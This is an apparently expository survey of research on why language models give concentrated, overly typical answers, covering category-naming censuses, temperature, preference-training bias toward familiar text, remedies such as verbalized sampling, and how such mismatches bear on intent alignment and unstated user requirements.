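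s(a) = −log₂((n_a + 1) / (N + V)).

N is the number of answers that all the other models gave for the category, n_a is how many of those were a, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers for trees, naming ten different trees, and 790 of the answers were "oak". "Oak" then scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models.

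Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. These scores correspond to typical answer probabilities of about 1 in 2 and 1 in 40. The score measures agreement with other models, not with people, so a high score can come from good but unusual answers or from bad ones. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave and found that 15 were valid. The invalid ones included "barometer" as a type of weather.

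A model can also give an unusual answer consistently. Claude Fable 5 named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit in all eight runs. It averaged only 1.6 different answers per category across eight runs, and Opus 4.5 averaged 1.2. In a category where models disagree, a single model's gradient can therefore be much steeper than the pooled one.

The one-word limit might have pushed models towards the obvious answer, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and counted the first answer each reply settled on. "Oak" made up 94% of answers with the limit and 95% without it. "Rose" fell from 93% to 85%, and "apple" and "blue" changed by a few points at most. The limit mattered more for people's names. When asked for a painter in one word, models most often said Picasso, but their longer replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of models from most to least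 unusual also changed a good deal, with a rank correlation of .58 between the two versions.

Asking for something unusual mostly shifts models' answers to a different small set. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain prompt, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

### People's first answers

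Parikh compared the models' answers with the 2004 American production norms in the 20 categories the two sets share, using the share of people who named each item first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while only 31% of people named it first.

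The two exceptions were occupations and countries. For occupations, "doctor" made up about a third of both people's and models' answers. For countries, two thirds of the people named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

Parikh warns that the people and the models did different tasks. The people listed as many members of each category as they could, while the models gave only one. The comparison uses only the first item each person listed, but someone about to write down a dozen trees has little reason to choose the first one carefully. The people were also American students from about 2004, so a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers.

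Small differences in wording can also change the answers. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone", the phrase in the norms. For the six categories whose wording differed from the norms, Parikh therefore used answers from 44 models to the norms' exact phrases.

Each model also answered eight times, while each person answered once. Parikh corrected for this by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The remaining differences in procedure may explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it.

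The models and the people had the same top answer in only 5 of those 14 categories. Most of the models' other choices were still ordinary, since 92% of their votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given.

Below the most common answer, the models' gradients differ from people's in order as well as steepness. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but the models named it in only 3 of 828 answers. If their gradient were steeper but in the same order as people's, orange would be their usual second choice. Their usual second choice was mango, which made up 77% of the answers other than apple, or about 13% of the total. Some of those answers come from models like Fable 5 that say "mango" every time. Tomato was the first vegetable named by 11% of people but made up 0.2% of the models' answers, and the models' usual alternative to carrot was broccoli. Models might avoid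 tomato because botanists call it a fruit, but that doesn't explain why they rarely name orange.

### Temperature and wording

In word association, models match people's most common answers more closely. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models 490 cue words, 100 times each, and asked for the first words that came to mind. About 100 people had already answered the same cues. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand" first, while Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest of the three models, did so in 100% of its runs. On average, people gave 38.4 different first answers to a cue, while Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8 and Qwen gave 1.4.

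Qwen tended to give answers that many people gave. By the researchers' measure, its answers were even more typical of people than people's own answers were. This can happen because people's answers vary. Someone who always says "sand" matches a randomly chosen person 47% of the time, while two randomly chosen people match only 23% to 29% of the time, depending on how the remaining people are split among the other 29 answers.

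The obvious remedy for a steep gradient is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A temperature T changes each probability p_i to

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

At T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Higher temperatures flatten these probabilities. For example, a temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 95% and 5% for two possible answers to 81% and 19%. For single words, temperature doesn't change which is more likely. It can make a model say "orange" more often, but it can't make "orange" more likely than "mango" if "mango" is more likely at T = 1.

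At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 33.8 different answers per cue, nearly as many as people, but they matched common human answers much less well than they did at a temperature of 1. Qwen gave only 2.6 different answers per cue even at a temperature of 2.

*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) asked 11 models for examples of 297 geographic categories and found that the same places kept coming up across models and temperatures. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 11 models consistently named the San Diego Zoo as a zoo, ten named the Everglades as a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris as a city. The study treats these places as prototypes, but the most common answer need not be the most typical item. The San Diego Zoo is far more famous than most zoos, so someone might name it first while thinking that an ordinary city zoo is a better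 example.

Requests for a country show more clearly why a model's most common answer is weak evidence of typicality. Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for a country 200 times with each of two phrasings, at a low temperature. "Name a country, please" produced Japan 168 times, while "Please name a country" produced Canada 104 times. GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 answers. Each model's answers were concentrated on one country, but that country changed with the model and with the position of "please", which has no bearing on how typical a country is.

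### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that gives the same answer every time may still contain information about the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the output. When they asked for the whole distribution in one call, the model gave the correct 70% and 30%.

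They measured the error as the total variation distance between two distributions p and q,

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For 100/0 against 70/30 it is 0.3. The researchers tried ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer at a time, some with a warning about bias or an instruction to reason step by step, and their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The two prompts that asked for a description had an average error of 0.03.

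Raising the temperature could not have closed this gap. For some targets, the top two options' log probabilities (natural log) differed by 14. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature of 14/ln(70/30), or about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

This test makes describing a distribution look too easy, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. The test may also understate the model's ability to sample, because each call starts afresh. A person asked only once for an answer that should be A 70% of the time might sensibly say A.

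Opinion surveys are a better test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different imaginary Americans, each with an age, income, party and other traits. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the real survey, while a single call asking how the public would answer had an error of 0.22. Three smaller models, tested on other questions, also did better by 0.07 to 0.16 when they described the distribution than when their answers were sampled.

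In more than half of the repeated cases, the same imaginary person gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Real people also mostly repeat their own answers, so the pooled error is stronger evidence than this repetition, because real people differ from one another much more than the imaginary ones did.

A rank correlation would miss this failure because it compares only the order of items, not how much more typical one is than the next. For out-of-office replies, a researcher might learn more about how typical a model considers each kind of reply by asking it which kinds people send, and how often, than by collecting 200 replies from it. Its answer still would not predict what it writes.

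### Rating properties and listing them

A related gap appears with abstract words such as "justice". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .76 on average, close to the estimated human ceiling of .87.

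The researchers also asked the models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For each group, the researchers checked whether the nouns that prompted many such answers from people also prompted many from the models. The best average correlation was .38, against a ceiling of about .97. The models listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions.

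The two tasks used different sets of words, but the gap remained on the 93 words they shared, where the models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling for ratings and 31.8% for lists. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not reliably more human-like lists.

Some of the gap in the lists may arise because models repeat themselves. The ceiling of .97 applies to averages over many people, but a model that lists nearly the same four properties in each of its ten runs is more like one person answering ten times, so its ceiling would probably be well below .97. The original participants were also German speakers, while the models worked with English translations. In a second experiment, which used another research team's human data for 235 abstract words, the best correlation was still .37 against a ceiling of .92.

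These results show that a model can rate a property much as people would but not mention it when people would. By analogy, a model might rate warmth as essential to a thank-you note and then write a rather cold one. The results don't show that models choose atypical instances, because listing properties of justice is a different task from giving an instance of a category.

### Whole texts

Long answers such as emails are rarely identical, so their similarity can't be measured by counting repeats, as it can for one-word answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and used 100 of them to test how similar models' answers are. Each model answered each request 50 times. For each model and request, the researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers, which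 was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosines from 0.71 to 0.82.

Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This second match is less surprising because both models come from the same company.

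The cosines are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests had cosines of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from the same data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median cosine of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them had cosines above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs had cosines above 0.8.

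Answers to the same request pass the cosine threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, so there is still a real effect. But a cosine of 0.8 is poor evidence that two answers share an idea, and it would be equally poor evidence that two out-of-office replies are of the same kind.

Labelling the content works better. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers they obtained, and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new answers from 15 other models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. As with the fruit in the census, one answer dominated and several others were much rarer. Much of the variety came from answers that offered more than one metaphor.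 Among the 617 new answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than models. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might also make that comparison very often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

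Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that could be classified. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or telling it to avoid what most models would write, lowered this share to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

A model's whole texts could be more concentrated than any single feature suggests, though nobody appears to have compared emails from models and people in this way. Suppose an out-of-office reply involves ten independent choices, such as whether to name a contact and whether to apologise. If people make the more common choice 60% of the time and a model makes it 90% of the time, all ten common features will appear together in 0.6% of people's replies and 35% of the model's.

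## How training shapes which instance comes first

When asked for a vegetable, the models in Parikh's census answered "carrot" 92% of the time and almost never "potato". A tendency like this could come from text prediction, supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

### Word frequency

Models do not seem to simply name whatever they have read about most. Parikh tested this with word counts from several large collections of text, comparing all the answers that any model had given in each of 96 categories. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity", the favourite answer to "Pick a word", ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

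Frequency doesn't explain the concentration of answers either. If models chose among the candidates in proportion to word frequency, their most common answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Exaggerating the differences in frequency wouldn't explain the difference, because a model that did so would answer "potato" even more often.

Frequency does have some influence. Within categories, more frequent words tended to receive more answers, with an average rank correlation of .30.

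The word counts are crude because they include every sense of a word, such as "orange" the colour and "rose" as the past tense of "rise". Parikh argues that this favours the frequency explanation, but it has the opposite effect for "orange", because it inflates the count for a fruit that models rarely name. A fairer test would count how often texts mention an item as a member of its category, as in "vegetables such as carrots". The census did not measure this, though it is closer to the kind of frequency that helped predict typicality in Barsalou's 1985 study.

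### Learning a category's features from text

Word counts also ignore what texts say about an item. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, studied how models learn the typical features of categories, for example that airplanes are fast. They used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, and two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 3, whose training text is public. For each context, they compared the probability of the expected word with that of the model's top prediction:

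G = log p("fast" | context) − log p(top prediction | context).

G is 0 if "fast" is the top prediction and negative otherwise. If a model applies its knowledge flexibly, G should be higher after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are". It should be about the same for red airplanes, lower for airplanes with broken engines, and lowest for slow airplanes.

Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour. The smallest model passed this test for 71% of the pairs, and two of the larger ones passed it for about 96%. But the share of pairs for which a helpful context raised G fell from 82% in the smallest model to about 50% in the largest. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the plain statement more strongly. Another possible reason is that G can't exceed 0, so a model that already predicts "fast" after "airplanes are" has no room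 to improve. This limit doesn't explain why models of every size mostly failed to rank a weakening context (broken engines) above a contradictory one (slow airplanes).

Success was only weakly related to how often a category and a feature appeared together in the training text, relative to chance. Even in the largest Pythia model, the correlation was only .13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. To test causes, the researchers trained small models from scratch on children's stories with invented facts such as "pezzdens are fast". A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explanations gave a pass rate of 51%, compared with 47% for plain repetition. The overall difference is small, but repetition left the models much less responsive to context. Helpful contexts raised G in only 3% of tests after repetition, compared with 62% after training on sentences that explained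 when the feature holds.

LECAT concerns features, not which item a model produces first, but it gives a reason to expect a model trained on thousands of near-identical out-of-office replies to reproduce the standard reply well and adapt it poorly to an unusual absence.

### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Base models already lean towards the answers that chatbots give. Parikh took about six common answers per category and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. The chatbots' top answer ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% for guessing. In the largest model tested, OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not change how often the chatbots' top answer ranked first (68%), but it raised that answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%.

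In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can also create a new favourite. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 980 examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about the five test topics, which included time and hope. The fine-tuned model nevertheless had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five.

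Researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. The added comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers when it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1% to 12% when it had been the sixth most common. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river.

Changing the prompt could also push the base model towards comparing time to a river, without further training. After a plain opening, its comparisons were as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful offer of help, as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of its metaphors used a river. Two other base models more often used a thief.

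Random numbers show a similar pattern. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random numbers using 100 different phrasings. The base models' favourite numbers depended on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrasing hardly mattered, and the answers closely followed a distribution that the base model had already produced for one of the phrasings. The researchers picked the closest of the 100 distributions after seeing the result, which makes the match less surprising, but the loss of sensitivity to phrasing doesn't depend on that choice. This suggests that a base model has many typicality gradients for the same category, depending on what kind of document it seems to be continuing, and that fine-tuning largely narrows these to one.

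Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results don't fully support this, since the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they included it five to seven times. That is less than 1% of a small training set, and real training sets contain millions of examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that other researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training.

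"Serendipity" may be another exception. Parikh found that the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, although it appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples.

### Typicality bias in preference training

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training makes models favour typical replies because the people who judge replies during training favour them. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so a judge may prefer the more conventional of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by its probability under a base model, which may not match people's typicality ratings.

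In preference training, each reply y gets a reward r(y). Developers train the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with:

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)).

Here p(y) is the probability of the reply under the starting model, π(y) is its probability under the trained model, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/p(y)) must therefore be the same for every reply, which means that

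π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that the reward consists of the reply's true quality u(y) and a bonus for familiar text:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y).

Since exp((α/β) log p(y)) equals p(y)^(α/β), the trained model's probabilities are

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1.

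Four equally good out-of-office replies might start with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives new probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The order is unchanged, so the rank correlation between the old and new probabilities is 1. But the model now writes the first reply 64 times as often as the last, instead of four times as often. For single-word answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to ⅓ would have the same effect.

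The order is guaranteed to stay the same only for individual texts, not for kinds of text. Suppose a formal reply has three wordings with a probability of 20% each, and a casual reply has one wording with 40%, so the formal kind leads by 60% to 40%. Cubing each probability gives the formal wordings a total of 0.024 and the casual one 0.064, so after rescaling the casual kind leads with 73%. A kind of email that people can word in many ways could therefore become less likely than one with a fixed wording.

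To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. People tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the reply that was more probable under a base model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

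However, when two replies are equally correct, a clumsy or badly organized one is likely to be both less helpful than a clear one and less probable under a base model. Part of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because they are based on log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole reply. With β = 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06, compared with 6.7 for a one-token answer. The evidence supports a bias towards familiar text, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to account for the sameness of long replies. The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, while developers usually start from a fine-tuned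 model that already concentrates its probability on fewer replies.

Preference training can reduce variety even if judges have no bias towards familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. The usual model of preferences sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 60% prefer word A, the odds are 1.5. After training, a model that started with equal probabilities would choose A with odds of 1.5^(1/β). For β = 0.1, that is about 58 to 1, or about 98% of the time.

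This mechanism can also change which word the model uses most often. If the starting model had used word A only 10% of the time, the trained model would use it about 87% of the time.

### Which stage matters most

Researchers disagree about whether models lose more variety in supervised fine-tuning or in preference training. Parikh asked the census questions of open models saved after each stage and found that their answers moved most towards those of other models during supervised fine-tuning. Part of this shift occurs because base models often don't answer the question at all.

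In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) blames preference training instead. The study sampled ten answers to each question and counted the questions for which all ten were alike. In the model Zephyr, the share of such questions rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4% after preference training. But this measure detects only a complete loss of variety. If fine-tuning reduced ten different answers to two and preference training then removed one of those, the count would rise only after preference training. The effect was also much smaller in Tülu 3, where only 0.5% of questions had ten similar answers at the end of training.

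Other comparisons suggest that the training stage that reduces variety most differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the effective number of continuations available to a model, during story writing. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it more in a model with 7 billion parameters, while preference training reduced it more in a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, using embeddings to measure how much answers differed in meaning.

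| Study | Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | OLMo 3.1 32B | Share of answers matching the census favourite | +31 points | +4 points |
| Parikh | Tülu 3 8B | Same | +17 points | −3 points |
| Liu | Zephyr | Questions with ten similar answers | +1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42% | −21% |
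| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −15% | −26% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Think | Variety in meaning | −62% | −4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Variety in meaning | −38% | −23% |

The last two rows point to a likely reason for the disagreement. Both versions went through the same training stages, but with different data. The examples for the Think version came from only two other models, and fine-tuning on them left little variety for preference training to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the second round of fine-tuning restored some of the variety the first had removed.

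Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. In creative writing, variety fell by about 63% in both versions, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On a set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 38% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, and that the rest came from the models making fewer mistakes.

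Developers can also change which answer comes first through training after the base stage. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same base model, but their most common answers in the census differed in 40 of 96 categories. One version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the other did so in only 7.

### Asking for several answers

Users who can't retrain a chatbot can still change the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for several replies and the probability of each, a method called verbalized sampling. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most probable joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets something closer to the distribution the model learned from text. The method exploits the gap Jang and colleagues found between describing a distribution and sampling from it.

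In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When the researchers used it to ask Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the model's average stated probability for each state closely matched how often that state appears in a large collection of web text, while ordinary requests kept producing California and Texas. The model had evidently retained frequency information that its first answers did not reflect.

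Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, can also help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests for one answer, for two different answers and for all possible answers. It scored sets of 50 answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the best possible total. The best model for each kind of request scored 18.5% when asked for one answer at a time, 19.7% when asked for two and 23.8% when asked for a full list.

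However, quality fell as the lists got longer, and answers requested one at a time were better on average. This is a problem for someone who needs a single email. The reply with the highest stated probability is the conventional one, and a reply chosen at random may be one of the weaker ones from the end of the list, so the user has to read the alternatives and pick one.

Each request also starts afresh, so the same five replies can come back every time. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied this problem in the names of characters in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Banning the most common names made other names common instead, and more than halved the share of names that real people have. The researchers reduced the repetition by having the model write a story with blanks for the names and then suggest several sets of names with probabilities. A separate program counted the names across stories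 and avoided overused ones. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. This would be harder to do for emails, because a program can count names much more easily than it can recognise two versions of the same apology.

### Changing the model

People with access to a model's parameters can also restore some of its layers to their state before fine-tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that this increased variety while keeping most answers correct, and that it worked well with verbalized sampling.

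More fine-tuning can also help, if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers are the same, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C(p) = Σ_y p(y)².

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by people's, where C is the probability that two independently drawn answers match. R is 1 when the model's answers vary as much as people's, above 1 when they vary less, and below 1 when they vary more. If people choose among four out-of-office replies with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their C is 0.30. If a model chooses the same replies with probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, its C is about 0.49, so R is about 1.6.

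The researchers fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could worsen the match, as with one model that started close to the human level but reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

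A second test used computer programs that people had written. Since two programs are almost never identical, the researchers compared their structure. Before fine-tuning, two of the four models produced more variety than people did, and two produced less. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

A model can have a ratio of 1 without giving the same answers as people. If it chose the four replies with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the reverse of people's order, R would still be 1 but ρ would be −1. Comparing a model with people therefore requires both measures.

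Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that a model's stories became less varied as they used more examples for ordinary fine-tuning. The two findings look opposed but are compatible if fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety in its examples. Survey answers come from thousands of people, while the example replies used to train chatbots cover a much narrower range.

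Springer and colleagues address this by labeling texts with their topic and other features during initial training, so that the model learns to choose a label before it writes. During fine-tuning, the model then learns how to write a reply for a given label, but not which label to choose. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the fine-tuned model and the base model.

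For out-of-office replies, the more direct approach would be to fine-tune a model on a few thousand replies that people have sent. The model's replies would then probably vary about as much as people's do, and leave out a contact about as often.

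## What a mismatch means for doing what the user intended

A model that left out the contact as often as people do would imitate their out-of-office replies well, but it would let down an employee who wanted a contact in hers. Whether that makes it a bad assistant depends on what an assistant is supposed to do. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

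The definition depends on the word "trying". In Christiano's example, an assistant thinks his employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, but she prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her, because he was trying to get what she wanted, even though he was wrong about what that was. Learning more about her tastes would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

By this standard, a model that writes a formal thank-you note for someone who wanted a playful one may be perfectly aligned, if it had no way to infer her preference. A model that correctly infers she wants a playful note and writes a formal one anyway would fail at intent alignment.

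Both models produce the same formal note, so the note alone can't show which kind of failure it was. One test is whether the model writes a playful note once the user says she wants one. If it does, it probably just lacked that information. But some cases are harder to classify. GPT-4o could describe the spread of people's survey answers much better than it reproduced that spread in its own answers. A model might likewise be able to say that this user probably wants a playful note and still write a formal one out of something like habit. That isn't ignorance, but it doesn't seem to be a motive either.

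Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise" and that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but few people try to have as many as possible. So even if preference training rewards conventional text, a model may not be trying to be conventional.

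### What requests leave out

Almost every request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out requirements the user has. A user who types "Write a thank-you note to my aunt for the scarf" doesn't mention that the note should be shorter than a page or that it shouldn't include a guess at the scarf's price. She relies on defaults that she expects the model to share. Stating them all would be tedious and might mislead, since people usually have a reason for mentioning an ordinary detail.

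In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from developers' published prompts. GPT-4o suggested the others, and the researchers kept the suggestions that at least one of three annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers checked the replies against all 20, using short programs and a language model that agreed with human checkers about 96% of the time.

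The three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met requirements less often when the prompt didn't state them, by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The average success rate for unstated requirements must have been higher than 41.1%, because models also met many of the other requirements some of the time.

The kinds of requirements the models guessed are more informative than the number. The models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% of those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. A model that reproduces the typical instance would show this pattern, because most explanations of code could open with a summary, but only some travel plans need a reminder about visas. In one of the researchers' examples, a request for a seven-day trip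 to China in July, the traveller may need to hear about both visas and the weather.

Unstated requirements were also more vulnerable to changes in the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Success rates usually stayed about the same or improved after an update, but they fell in 22.9% of comparisons. For unstated requirements, they fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of comparisons, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. Users who relied on getting skimmable text without asking for it would have had no warning of the change.

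Stating every requirement in the prompt worked badly as a solution. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated, but with 19 stated, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A typical GPT-4o reply therefore missed about three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted, but models missed others even without a conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

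A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state raised average success by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It tended to drop requirements that models meet without being told, so the prompts in effect described only where the desired text departs from the model's defaults. A person can do the same only if they know those defaults.

These models are now old, and current ones probably handle 19 instructions better. The study also concerns developers, whose prompts have to work for many customers without supervision. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who asks for a single text can try again if she notices that the first is wrong.

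### Four kinds of mismatch

Whether she notices depends on how the model's idea of the category differs from hers.

The model and the user may differ on which item is most typical. For example, someone in Leeds asks for a pancake recipe and gets one for thick American pancakes, when she wanted thin ones to eat with lemon and sugar. She will probably spot the baking powder in the list of ingredients, and she will need to send only one more message to correct the mistake.

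The model may agree with people about which item is most typical but favor that item more strongly than they do. Suppose nine colleagues each ask a chatbot for a birthday message for Priya and copy the result into her card. Each message is fine on its own, but Priya reads nearly the same one nine times. Users are least likely to notice this kind of mismatch, because they can't tell from one reply how much replies vary, and the person affected may never have used the model.

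The model may supply average features when the user wants ideal ones. If most packing lists for a hiking trip leave out blister plasters, a typical list will too, and the user may not have them when she needs them. This can be the most serious mismatch, particularly if the list omits something essential, such as a visa. It is also the hardest to detect by comparing typicality gradients, because the model and the user may agree perfectly about which packing lists are typical even though she wanted an ideal one.

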